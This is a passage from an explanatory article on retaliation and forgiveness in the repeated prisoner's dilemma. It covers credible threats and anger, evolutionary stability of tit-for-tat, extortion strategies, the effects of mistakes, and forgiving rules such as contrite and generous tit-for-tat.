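- They mix peaceful and hostile acts if p − q is exactly c/b. Each then earns the same whatever they do, and so has no reason to change.

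If restraint loses a player 1 point and gives the other side 3, players can overlook two thirds of all defections and still deter them. The hostile equilibrium is just as stable, because an enemy has no reason to keep making friendly gestures that are returned only one time in three.

Lesigang and colleagues' method also covers games with more than two moves. In one such game, players can go beyond withholding cooperation and give up some of their own payoff to inflict a loss on each other. This makes peace easier to sustain, because an occasional harsh response can replace several mild ones. Constant mutual punishment can't be an equilibrium, though, because a player who stopped punishing would keep that payoff and lose nothing else.

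These results concern Nash equilibrium, so they show which mixtures of retaliation deter but not whether a victim would want to carry them out. The exact figures also do not apply to the standard payoffs, which are not additive. Under those payoffs, a player who cooperates instead of defecting scores 2 points less if the other player cooperates and 1 point less if the other defects.

### Anger, habit and reputation

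A threat can deter even when carrying it out would be unprofitable, if the person who makes it will carry it out anyway. The programs in Axelrod's tournaments were in this position because nobody could change them during a match. A person who hits back out of habit is in a similar position.

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the general idea that people can gain by limiting their own freedom to choose. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, give the example of a house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer and storms out. The buyer can hold out against a calm seller, who might eventually accept the offer, but a furious one may well throw away a good sale. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* that natural selection shaped emotions partly for this purpose. In Collins's (2012) summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*,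 anger prompts people to punish a cheat even when they would decide, if they were calm, that it wasn't worth it.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) turned this into a model and tested it in *Credible Threats*. In one version of their game, the first player can share $20, keeping $7 and leaving $13, or grab $17 and leave $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or destroy all the money, leaving both with nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept the $3.

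In the model, frustration is the gap between what a person expected and the best they can still get. A second player who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of 10. Anger makes the other person's gain unpleasant in proportion to this frustration, so accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, where 17 is the other person's gain and θ measures how prone the player is to anger. Destroying the money is worth zero, and the player prefers it if θ is above about 0.018. A second player who expected a grab feels no frustration and takes the $3. Sending a threat can therefore help make it credible. If the sender believes it will work, they expect $13, and a grab will make them angrier than it otherwise would.

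Dufwenberg and colleagues had 294 people play versions of this game for 20 rounds, with a stranger each time. In half of the sessions, the second player could send a message before the first player moved. In the simplest form of the game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When first players grabbed, second players who had made a threat destroyed the money 43% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had sent another message. The δ thresholds can't explain these results, because players paired for only one round have no shared future.

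People chose their own messages, however, and may have made threats when they were already inclined to punish. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for who was playing and for the payoffs, but the overall rate of punishment was 30% whether or not players could send messages. More than half of the threats that failed to deter were not carried out. Anger makes some costly threats believable, but second players punished much less often when punishing cost more. Without messages, they punished 65% of grabs when it cost them $1 and 8% when it cost $5. First players seem to have anticipated this, since sharing fell from 68% to 8%.

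An angry face can make a demand more effective. In an experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe, one player proposed how to divide a dollar and the other could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Before making an offer, the proposer received a written demand and saw a short film of an actress presented as the responder. When the demand was for 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if her face was neutral. Her expression made no difference when the demand was for an even split, which people commonly do insist on. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* interprets such expressions as honest signals of commitment. The experiment can't show that they are honest, though, because the proposers were responding to an actress who was following instructions.

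Reputation can make a threat of retaliation credible without any emotion if other people are watching. Anna lost 3.7 points by retaliating against Ben, but she would lose 3 from each unanswered defection by someone else. If her retaliation prevents two such defections within the next four rounds, she comes out ahead. This argument has a gap when everybody knows which opponent will be the last. *Reputation and Repeated Games* illustrates it with a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of 20 towns and wants to scare off the rest by fighting the first few. In the last town, the store has no later competitor to deter, so it will not fight. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town can't deter the twentieth competitor, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. A later section returns to known endings.

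Commitment through anger also has a drawback that a calculated threat does not, because an angry person carries out the threat even after it has failed to deter. Frank knew this. According to an article in Prospect, he began his book with the Hatfields, an American family who massacred members of another, the McCoys, in revenge and provoked further revenge against themselves. The killing continued even though each family had every reason to believe the other's threats.

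## Whether retaliators can spread and hold their ground

Frank's account of anger assumes that people who hit back do well enough, on average, to leave children or imitators who also hit back. Evolutionary game theorists study when this happens. They model a large population whose members meet in pairs to play a repeated game. Rules that score well become more common through inheritance or imitation, as in Axelrod's simulation of later generations. Occasionally someone tries a new rule, which theorists call a mutant even when the person chose it deliberately.

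### Ties and evolutionary stability

V(i, j) is the total points that a player with rule i gets against a player with rule j. Rule i is a best reply to itself if V(i, i) ≥ V(j, i) for every other rule j. Tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself when δ is at least 2/3. This condition rules out mutants that do better than the residents, but not mutants that do equally well. At δ = 0.9, an unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players gets 30 points from each partner, the same as everyone else, so unconditional cooperation can become more common by chance.

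Maynard Smith's definition of evolutionary stability deals with such ties. As set out by Kuhn (2025), in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, it requires that for every other rule j, either

V(i, i) > V(j, i), or V(i, i) = V(j, i) and V(i, j) > V(j, j).

For a strategy to resist invasion by mutants, any mutant must do worse than the residents against residents or, if it ties there, worse than the residents against other mutants. Tit-for-tat doesn't meet this condition because unconditional cooperation ties with it in both comparisons. If nobody makes mistakes, no rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma can meet it.

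A weaker version replaces the last > with ≥. Mutants may then linger, but a few mutants of any single kind can't drive out the residents. Tit-for-tat meets this weaker standard when δ is above 2/3, and always defecting meets it at any δ. Either a peaceful population or a hostile one can therefore last, but this doesn't explain how a population could change from one to the other.

### Getting started among defectors

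A lone tit-for-tat player among unconditional defectors does slightly worse than they do, because it cooperates once with each of them. These are the totals at δ = 0.9:

| Points for | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 14 | 10 |

Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton pointed out that the result changes if the newcomers arrive in a cluster and meet one another more often than chance would bring about. Suppose that a tit-for-tat player has a proportion p of its meetings with other tit-for-tat players. Its average is 30p + 9(1 − p). The defectors vastly outnumber the newcomers, so they meet almost nobody but each other and average 10. The newcomers do better if

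30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, so 21p > 1, so p > 1/21.

Retaliators need less than 5% of their meetings to be with each other in order to spread among defectors. This is because a retaliator scores 20 points more with a peaceful partner than a defector scores with another defector, and only 1 point less with an exploitative partner.

With the standard payoffs, the general threshold is (1 − δ)/(3 − δ). It is about one meeting in 580 at the δ of Axelrod's second tournament and one in five at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, the newcomers could begin to spread but could not hold their ground, because δ is too low for tit-for-tat to be a best reply to itself.

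Something has to bring the newcomers together, such as living near each other. If everyone meets at random instead, defectors also meet tit-for-tat players and score 14 points against each. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, those players average 9 + 21x points and defectors average 10 + 4x, so tit-for-tat spreads only if x is above 1/17, which means at least six people in a village of 100.

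Arriving in a cluster does not help defectors invade. In a tit-for-tat population, a defector gets 14 points from each resident and 10 from each fellow defector, both less than the 30 that residents get from each other. Axelrod concluded that cooperation based on reciprocity, once established, could protect itself in a way that universal defection could not.

### The mutants that undermine tit-for-tat

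That conclusion holds against one kind of invader at a time. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, considered two kinds arriving together. A pure strategy never chooses its moves at random.

In their example, the residents play tit-for-tat. A few players use the more lenient tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and a few use "suspicious" tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and copies the partner afterwards. At δ = 0.9, they score as follows:

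| Points for | Against tit-for-tat | Against tit-for-two-tats | Against suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| **Suspicious tit-for-tat** | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat players answer the suspicious player's opening defection and fall into alternating retaliation with it, while tit-for-two-tats players ignore the defection and both sides cooperate from the second round on. The suspicious players do worst of all in a population made up mostly of tit-for-tat players, so the retaliation punishes them. But the retaliators lose 3.3 points each time, while the tit-for-two-tats players lose nothing and get the highest average in the population. They come out ahead in this way whenever δ is above 2/3, for the same reason that Anna would rather not have carried out her threat against Ben.

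The argument extends to every pure strategy when the future matters enough. Players who share a rule always play the same sequence of moves with each other, and a mutant can play that sequence too but respond differently to other moves. One can then design a third rule that makes those other moves and rewards the mutant's response more than the residents'. Universal defection is vulnerable too. Among unconditional defectors, a suspicious tit-for-tat player gets the same 10 points as everyone else, but against tit-for-two-tats it gets 32, while an unconditional defector gets 17.6.

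Mistakes can change this result. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of error and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Because errors can produce any sequence, strategies that would respond differently to one eventually do so and get different scores. Tit-for-tat does not meet this condition because it is not the best response to itself after a single defection. Win-stay, lose-shift (explained in a later section) can meet it if errors are rare and cooperation is valuable enough, according to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*.

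### How large a majority retaliators need

The damage the lenient mutants do depends on how people change their rules. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, consider a population in which everyone copies whoever did best in the last generation. Everyone would then switch to tit-for-two-tats at once, and someone who defected every other round could easily exploit them, averaging 40.5 points to the residents' 30.

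If each rule instead grows in proportion to its score, as in Axelrod's simulation, the population barely changes. When it starts with 98% tit-for-tat and 1% of each mutant, the suspicious players lose about an eighth of their share every generation. Tit-for-two-tats loses its advantage as they disappear, and its share rises only from 1% to about 1.02%.

In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) used a standard gradual process of this kind to ask how common a rule must be to hold its ground. They proved that rules that retaliate but never defect first need the smallest share of the population. The less a rule's users earn from each other, the larger the share it needs, and pure defection needs the largest. In the random-meeting example above, tit-for-tat players can hold their own against unconditional defectors with just over 1/17 of the population, whereas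 the defectors need more than 16/17. These are not the minimum shares in the theorem, because other invaders can be harder to resist. Bendor and Swistak conclude that part of Axelrod's evolutionary story was false, but that his main intuition about retaliation was right in the specific sense that these retaliatory rules need the smallest share.

Their later article deals with the harsher case, in which a rule must survive however people choose what to copy. No pure rule can do so if it depends only on how a partner has treated its user, because lenient players can always leave the punishing to others. To stop them, a rule must require its users to punish people for how they treat third parties, including people who fail to punish.

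Bendor and Swistak's example is a rule called "conformity". At the start, a player who uses it regards everyone as a friend. Anyone who defects against a friend or cooperates with a foe becomes a foe for good, and the player defects against foes. With the standard payoffs and a δ close to 1, this rule can survive under any process of change if it has at least two thirds of the population. Suppose its share is p. A violator averages 1 point a round from those who follow the rule and at most 5 from everyone else. Those who follow it average 3 from each other and at least 1 from everyone else. They do at least as well if

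3p + (1 − p) ≥ p + 5(1 − p), so p ≥ 2/3.

Under this rule, an onlooker who tolerates an offence also counts as an offender. This shares the burden of retaliation among more people, but it also draws more of them into each quarrel. Bendor and Swistak prove that similar rules can uphold any level of cooperation above zero, even a low one, so a group may punish its members for being too friendly.

### Why peace and hostility alternate

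A mutant strategy that earns exactly as much as the residents can still spread by chance. Another strategy, which could not have invaded the original population, can then invade by exploiting the mutant. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion. When the future matters enough, every strategy is vulnerable to one, so populations can leave either peace or hostility this way.

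The most common illustration uses only unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and unconditional defection. In a peaceful population, the proportions of unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players drift. At δ = 0.9, a defector gets 50 points from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a tit-for-tat player. If a share y of the population cooperates unconditionally, a lone defector averages 50y + 14(1 − y), which exceeds the residents' 30 when y is above 4/9. Until then, the decline in retaliators goes unnoticed because nobody has had a reason to retaliate.

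Once defectors arrive, tit-for-tat players regain an advantage over unconditional cooperators, because they get 9 points from each defector while unconditional cooperators get none. If enough tit-for-tat players are left, they outlast the defectors, who run out of victims. Otherwise defectors take over until a new cluster of retaliators forms. Bendor and Swistak describe a simulation of these three strategies by Peyton Young and Dean Foster, in which drift eventually destroyed cooperation even when almost everyone started with tit-for-tat.

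Using only three rules makes the cycle easy to follow but leaves out rules that might interrupt it. Lesigang and colleagues simulated imitation among a much larger set of rules, in a game that also had a moderately cooperative move. The equilibria most resistant to invasion tended to be those in which players used few of the available moves with each other.

### Extortion

Tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy. Such a strategy sets its probabilities of cooperating after each outcome so that the two players' long-run average scores satisfy a fixed linear equation, whatever the partner does. The name comes from a step in the proof that makes the determinant of a matrix zero. Tit-for-tat enforces equal scores. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that related strategies could enforce an advantage for the player using them.

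One such rule ensures that its user's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the partner's gain. With the standard payoffs, the user can do this by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the partner, and never after mutual defection. The partner does best by cooperating every time, which earns the partner about 1.9 points a round and the user about 3.7. Any resistance lowers both scores.

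Extortioners do badly against each other. Each rule requires its user's gain to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so both players get 1 point a round. An extortioner also gets 1 point a round against tit-for-tat, because the two scores must then be equal. A rule that depends on partners giving in earns fewer points as it becomes common. The Scientist's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* (2013) reports a study in which a selfish strategy from this period declined in an evolving population.

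### What changes in large populations

For years, simulations suggested that reciprocity could keep a population cooperative only if helping took little from the helper compared with the benefit it gave. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that this result depended largely on the simulated populations being small and new rules appearing rarely.

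In Nowak's model, each player picks one random partner per generation, and each pair plays an infinitely repeated game. Players can also be picked by others, so they play two games on average. Each player then either adopts a random new rule, with probability μ, or compares scores with a randomly chosen member of the population. The higher the other player's score is relative to their own, the more likely they are to copy that player's rule. The simpler rules consist of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. The more complex rules depend on the last two rounds and have sixteen probabilities. Even the most consistent rule has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the opposite move.

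With 100 players and μ at 0.01%, many versions of the prisoner's dilemma stayed at low payoffs. With 1,000 players and μ at 1%, the simpler rules reached the maximum average payoff in every version that Nowak tried. The simpler rules fell short of the maximum in most games of chicken, but rules with a two-round memory reached it. Populations came to take turns exploiting each other in games where doing so pays more than steady cooperation. The usual definition of the prisoner's dilemma excludes such games.

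In the most demanding test, which used additive payoffs, populations of 1,000 and 10,000 kept up high levels of cooperation even when a player who cooperated gave up 99.7% as much as the other player gained.

Mutation affects both halves of the cycle. A hostile period lasts until mutation supplies rules resembling tit-for-tat, which then form a cluster and displace the defectors. More frequent mutation brings these rules sooner. A cooperative period usually ends when the retaliators drift towards leniency. More mutation shortened cooperative periods in populations of 100, but in populations of 500 or 1,000 it left their length unchanged or increased it, up to a point. Nowak attributes the result in larger populations to a diverse mix of rules that slows the drift to unconditional cooperation. This may work as in the three-rule example, where retaliators score higher than unconditional cooperators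 as long as a few defectors are present.

In a population of 1,000 under strong selection, cooperation prevailed nearly all the time when the mutation rate μ was between 0.5% and 5%. Below 0.01%, the population spent more time in defection than in cooperation. Above 5%, random new rules overwhelmed selection, and payoffs stayed at a middling level.

These findings weaken the earlier pessimism considerably. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), for example, assumed in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* that mutations were so rare that everyone usually followed the same rule. This assumption makes the calculations manageable, but it removes the variety that protects large populations in Nowak's model. Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem is unaffected, because it concerns whether a single rule can last, whereas Nowak's populations stay cooperative while the rules within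 them keep changing.

The result depends on which new rules people try. Nowak made mutants likely to have probabilities close to 0 or 1, as tit-for-tat does. When mutants were equally likely to have any probabilities, few games reached the maximum. In the main simulations, every pair also keeps meeting forever, which makes retaliation as effective as it can be. A small, isolated group whose members seldom try anything new is more like the populations of 100, where cooperation often failed.

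## How one mistake becomes lasting retaliation

Most of the calculations so far assume that players do what they intend and see correctly what the other did. Under those assumptions, two tit-for-tat players who start peacefully never have a reason to retaliate. In real quarrels, people blurt out things they don't mean and hear insults that nobody intended. Even rare mistakes like these can seriously harm two tit-for-tat players.

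### Who knows about the mistake

Suppose Ben means to be civil to Anna but says something rude. This is an error of action. They both know what he said, and Ben also knows that he didn't mean it. When Anna retaliates, he can see why, and he could apologise or put up with it.

Now suppose Ben says something friendly and Anna hears an insult. This is an error of perception. Anna retaliates because she thinks Ben started the quarrel, but to Ben this looks like an unprovoked attack. Neither knows there has been a mistake, so neither sees any reason to apologise.

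Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, illustrates errors of action and errors of perception with incidents from the Cold War. The error of action occurred in January 1968, when an American B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland. In September 1983, Korean Air Lines Flight 007 strayed into prohibited airspace and Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet government later said the airliner had been spying. Ioannou counts this as an error of perception, but if the Soviet claim was sincere, the case involved both kinds of error, because the aircraft strayed by accident and the Soviets took this for a hostile act.

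Ioannou adds a third kind of mistake, in which players are wrong about their own last move. If Ben was rude but remembers being civil, he will see Anna's retaliation as unprovoked, just as if she had misheard him, even though she heard him correctly.

A tit-for-tat player can't use these differences. Anna defects after both real and imagined insults, so if the two kinds of mistake are equally likely, they produce the same pattern of moves. The distinction matters for rules that also depend on the player's own conduct. In *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) found that one such rule, contrite tit-for-tat, recovers from errors of action but not from errors of perception. In *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors*, Ioannou also found that errors of perception did more harm in simulations of evolving rules.

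### What the second mistake does

Anna and Ben both play tit-for-tat, and Ben defects by mistake in round two. The table shows two ways the match could continue, with mistakes in bold.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, first version | C | **D** | C | D | C | C | C |
| Anna, first version | C | C | D | C | **C** | C | C |
| Ben, second version | C | **D** | C | D | **D** | D | D |
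| Anna, second version | C | C | D | C | D | D | D |

In both versions, Anna retaliates in round three and Ben answers her in round four. Without another mistake, they would take turns defecting forever. In round five, Anna is due to defect and Ben is due to cooperate. If Anna cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating, but if Ben defects by mistake, both defect from then on.

If accidental defection and accidental cooperation are equally likely, the second mistake is as likely to end the quarrel as to turn it into mutual defection. Mutual defection is harder to leave, because one accidental act of cooperation only brings back alternating retaliation. The next mistake must also be an accidental act of cooperation to restore peace.

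### A quarter of the time in each state

Each player makes the opposite of the intended move with probability ε, independently of any other mistakes. Ben's move is written first, so DC means Ben defects and Anna cooperates. The four possible outcomes of a round form a Markov chain, which means the probabilities for the next round depend only on the current one.

| This round | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
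|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| **CD** | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| **DC** | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| **DD** | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

After CD, for example, Ben intends to defect and Anna intends to cooperate, so the next round is DC unless someone makes a mistake.

Imagine a large number of pairs, with a quarter of them in each state. The share in CC in the next round will be

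¼[(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε) + ε²] = ¼[(1 − ε) + ε]² = ¼.

The other three columns also add up to 1, so all four shares stay at a quarter. If ε is above 0 and below 1, a pair can get from any state to any other, and in the long run it spends a quarter of its time in each, however it started. The average payoff is therefore

(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

points a round, as Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, also report. Without mistakes it would be 3. Two people who tossed a coin for every move would average 2.25 as well.

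The pair spends a quarter of its time at peace whatever the error rate ε, because a lower ε lengthens peace and quarrels in the same proportion. At ε = 0.01, a peaceful pair goes about 50 rounds on average before someone makes a mistake. It then takes about 150 rounds to return to peace, because half of all second mistakes lead to mutual defection instead of peace. At ε = 0.001, the figures are about 500 and 1,500.

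Alternating retaliation takes up half of the time but causes only a third of the loss, because each player still averages 2.5 points a round, half a point less than under mutual cooperation. The rest of the loss comes from mutual defection, which lowers each player's score by 2 points a round.

Game theorists noticed the problem soon after Axelrod's tournaments. Reinhard Selten had developed a way to test strategies by supposing that a player's hand may tremble and make the wrong move. In 1984, he and Peter Hammerstein published a commentary on gaps in "the logic of tit for tat", which Imhof and colleagues cite as an early source for the point that tit-for-tat isn't evolutionarily stable. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, then showed that even arbitrarily low levels of noise drastically worsen tit-for-tat's performance.

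The shares are equal only if mistakes are as likely to turn a hostile act into a peaceful one as the reverse. Some mistakes do create peace, as when an intended insult goes unheard. But if every mistake were hostile, two tit-for-tat players would eventually reach permanent mutual defection. Tit-for-tat's match against Joss, the tournament program that sometimes defected without provocation, ended this way. A later section discusses evidence that people's perceptions are biased toward seeing hostility.

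### Short and long interactions

The long-run average can be misleading about a short acquaintance. Ben's move in round ten copies Anna's in round nine, which copied Ben's in round eight, and so on back to the first round. His move is peaceful if the number of mistakes along this chain is even, because a second mistake cancels the first. The probability of a peaceful move in round t is therefore

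½[1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ],

which starts near 1 and falls towards ½. Anna's move in the same round belongs to a separate chain, so one can multiply the two probabilities to get the chance of each outcome. With the standard payoffs, this gives the following averages:

| Rounds played | Chance of no mistakes at ε = 0.01 | Points a round at ε = 0.01 | Points a round at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 2.94 | 2.99 |
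| 50 | 37% | 2.77 | 2.97 |
| 200 | 2% | 2.46 | 2.90 |
| 1,000 | almost none | 2.29 | 2.62 |

Two people who deal with each other ten times will probably never have a problem, but over a thousand dealings they can expect most of the damage that mistakes can do, even if they make them at the same rate.

This complicates the earlier argument for a long future. Tit-for-tat deters attacks only if δ, the weight of the next round, is high enough, but a high δ also gives mistakes more time to lower the players' scores. At δ = 0.9, a mistake rate of 1% reduces each player's expected total only from 30 points to about 29. At the same mistake rate and the δ of Axelrod's second tournament, about 0.997, two tit-for-tat players would average about 2.4 points a round instead of 3. This is one reason tit-for-tat fell down the ranking when Knight and colleagues added noise. Ioannou describes another tournament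 with random shocks, in which tit-for-tat came eighth of thirteen.

In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise reduced people's cooperation with a partner who followed tit-for-tat. They give the example of someone who can't answer an email because the local network has failed.

### How mistakes break ties

Mistakes break the tie between tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators. Imhof and colleagues derive approximate long-run payoffs for small ε, which give these figures for the standard payoffs and ε = 0.01:

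| Points a round for | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.25 | 3.01 | 1.02 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2.96 | 2.99 | 0.04 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.03 |

An unconditional cooperator who defects by mistake suffers one retaliation and doesn't answer it, so the quarrel ends there. Against a tit-for-tat partner, an unconditional cooperator therefore scores 2.96 points a round, while another tit-for-tat player would score 2.25. Mistakes thus let unconditional cooperators spread through a population of tit-for-tat players by scoring higher, rather than by chance. Once unconditional cooperators make up about half of the population, defectors score even higher than they do.

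Imhof and colleagues studied a large population with noise, rare mutations and only these three rules. The population spent almost all its time in unconditional defection. Without unconditional cooperators, it would have settled on tit-for-tat. The result depends on this short list of rules, since Nowak's more varied populations, described in the previous section, stayed cooperative despite occasional mistakes.

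Mistakes also remove the guarantee that a tit-for-tat player will never fall more than 5 points behind. Against an unconditional defector, the gap in the table is 0.05 points a round, so it grows by 5 points every hundred rounds. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) reports that tit-for-tat generally stops enforcing equal scores when players can misread each other's moves.

Mistakes can make a population more stable by breaking ties between strategies. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd found that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable when players make mistakes. Two examples are a modified version of tit-for-tat and unconditional defection.

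Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, ties with unconditional defectors when nobody makes mistakes. At an error rate of ε = 0.01, it scores 1.02 points a round against a defector, while defectors score 1.03 against each other. It scores less because it responds to a defector's accidental cooperation by cooperating, which the defector exploits. So mistakes can help to stabilise a hostile population as well as a peaceful one.

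*Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* likewise finds that some conditionally cooperative strategies become stable when players make mistakes, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost.

### How forgiving tit-for-tat is

Axelrod called tit-for-tat forgiving because it cooperates as soon as its partner does, and it is forgiving compared with grim trigger. Two grim-trigger players with a 1% mistake rate end up with about 1.03 points a round, less than half of what two tit-for-tat players get.

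A tit-for-tat player forgives only after the partner cooperates. When both players use tit-for-tat and both have just defected, each waits for the other to cooperate first. They can keep defecting indefinitely, even though each would cooperate as soon as the other did.

When two tit-for-tat players retaliate alternately, one cooperates and the other defects in each round. The player who cooperates is copying the other's last move, not offering peace, and will copy the other's defection in the next round. To end the cycle deliberately, one player would have to leave a defection unanswered, which tit-for-tat never allows.

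## Rules that end a hostile exchange

Game theorists have proposed several rules that, unlike tit-for-tat, sometimes leave a defection unanswered. The rules differ in which player shows restraint and in how easily an aggressor can exploit that restraint.

### One mistake under six rules

Suppose Anna and Ben follow the same rule and Ben defects by mistake in round two. The table shows what happens if neither makes another mistake, listing Ben's move first. The last two columns compare each player's undiscounted total with the total from unbroken cooperation.

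| Rule both follow | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Ben | Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | −½ a round | −½ a round |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | CC | DC | CC | CC | CC | CC | +2 | −3 |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC | CC | −1 | −1 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC | 0 | −5 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3** (one possible run) | CC | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC | 0 on average | −3 on average |
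| **Grim trigger** | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | −2 a round | −2 a round |

Under tit-for-two-tats, Anna ignores the single defection, and Ben keeps the 2 points he gained by mistake.

Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, requires the offender to make amends. As Boerlijst and colleagues describe it, each player has a good or a bad standing. Cooperating always earns a good standing. Defecting earns a bad one, unless a player in good standing defects against a player in bad standing. Contrite players choose to defect only in that case. Ben's mistake puts him in bad standing, so he cooperates in round three while Anna retaliates. Because her retaliation leaves her in good standing, he doesn't retaliate in turn.

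Under win-stay, lose-shift, players repeat their last move if it brought T or R and change it if it brought P or S. Ben got 5 points from his mistaken defection, so he defects again. Anna got nothing and switches to defection. Both then get 1 point, so both switch to cooperation.

A generous tit-for-tat player lets each defection pass with probability q. The exchange continues only as long as nobody does so, and the expected number of retaliations is

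(1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³ + … = (1 − q)/q.

This is 2 when q = 1/3 and 9 when q = 1/10. When q = 1/3, one in three mistakes provokes no retaliation.

If each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time, a pair makes about two mistakes every hundred rounds. When both players follow the same rule, they then average about 2.99 points each a round with tit-for-two-tats, 2.98 with contrite tit-for-tat, 2.97 with generous tit-for-tat and 2.95 with win-stay, lose-shift. Two ordinary tit-for-tat players average 2.25. Any of the four rules removes nearly all the damage from mistakes of this kind, provided both players follow it. The four rules' results differ more when the other player follows a different rule.

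### How much generosity is safe

If Ben knows that Anna is generous, he may defect on purpose. Suppose first that he raids her once and then goes back to cooperating. He gains T − R in the round of the raid. In the next round, Anna retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs him R − S. If he is very patient, the raid fails to pay when

T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), so q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

He could also defect all the time. Anna would then cooperate in a proportion q of rounds, and he would average qT + (1 − q)P. This is no better than peace when

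q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

Anna has to deter both plans, so her generosity must not exceed the smaller of the two limits:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The standard payoffs give 1/3 for the first limit and 1/2 for the second, so she can leave a third of all defections unanswered. The second limit is smaller when mutual hostility is nearly as good as peace; for example, it would fall to 1/5 if P were 2.5. With additive payoffs, the two limits are equal.

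Above the limit, raiding becomes profitable. If Anna forgives half of Ben's defections, he can alternate between defecting and cooperating and average 3.25 points a round, while she averages 2. A less patient opponent is harder to deter, because retaliation comes a round after the gain. The limit is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and falls to zero at δ = 2/3, where even strict tit-for-tat only just deters a raid.

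A player can see how often the other has retaliated so far but not the other's q, and a whole population can become too generous without anyone noticing. In Nowak's simulations, cooperation usually broke down this way.

In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), Axelrod describes a player exploiting her opponent's generosity. At a conference in 1988, he had two specialists in security policy, Catherine Kelleher of the United States and Sergei Blagovolin of the Soviet Union, play a noisy prisoner's dilemma in front of an audience. Each move had a one-in-six chance of coming out wrong. Players learned afterwards whether their own move had gone wrong, but never whether the other's had. Kelleher defected in six of the nine rounds and Blagovolin in four. Blagovolin said later that he had attributed most of her defections to error, because he expected Americans, and women in particular, to be cooperative.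 Kelleher had expected him to think so and had defected on purpose.

She finished with 25 points and he with 15. Axelrod calculated that if both had played contrite tit-for-tat and the same three moves had gone wrong, she would have had 27 points and he 22, so exploiting him also lowered her own score slightly.

### Where the other rules fail

Tit-for-two-tats is the easiest of these rules to exploit. A partner who defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points a round, while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 1.5. Tester, the tournament program that probed for weak opponents, gained points this way.

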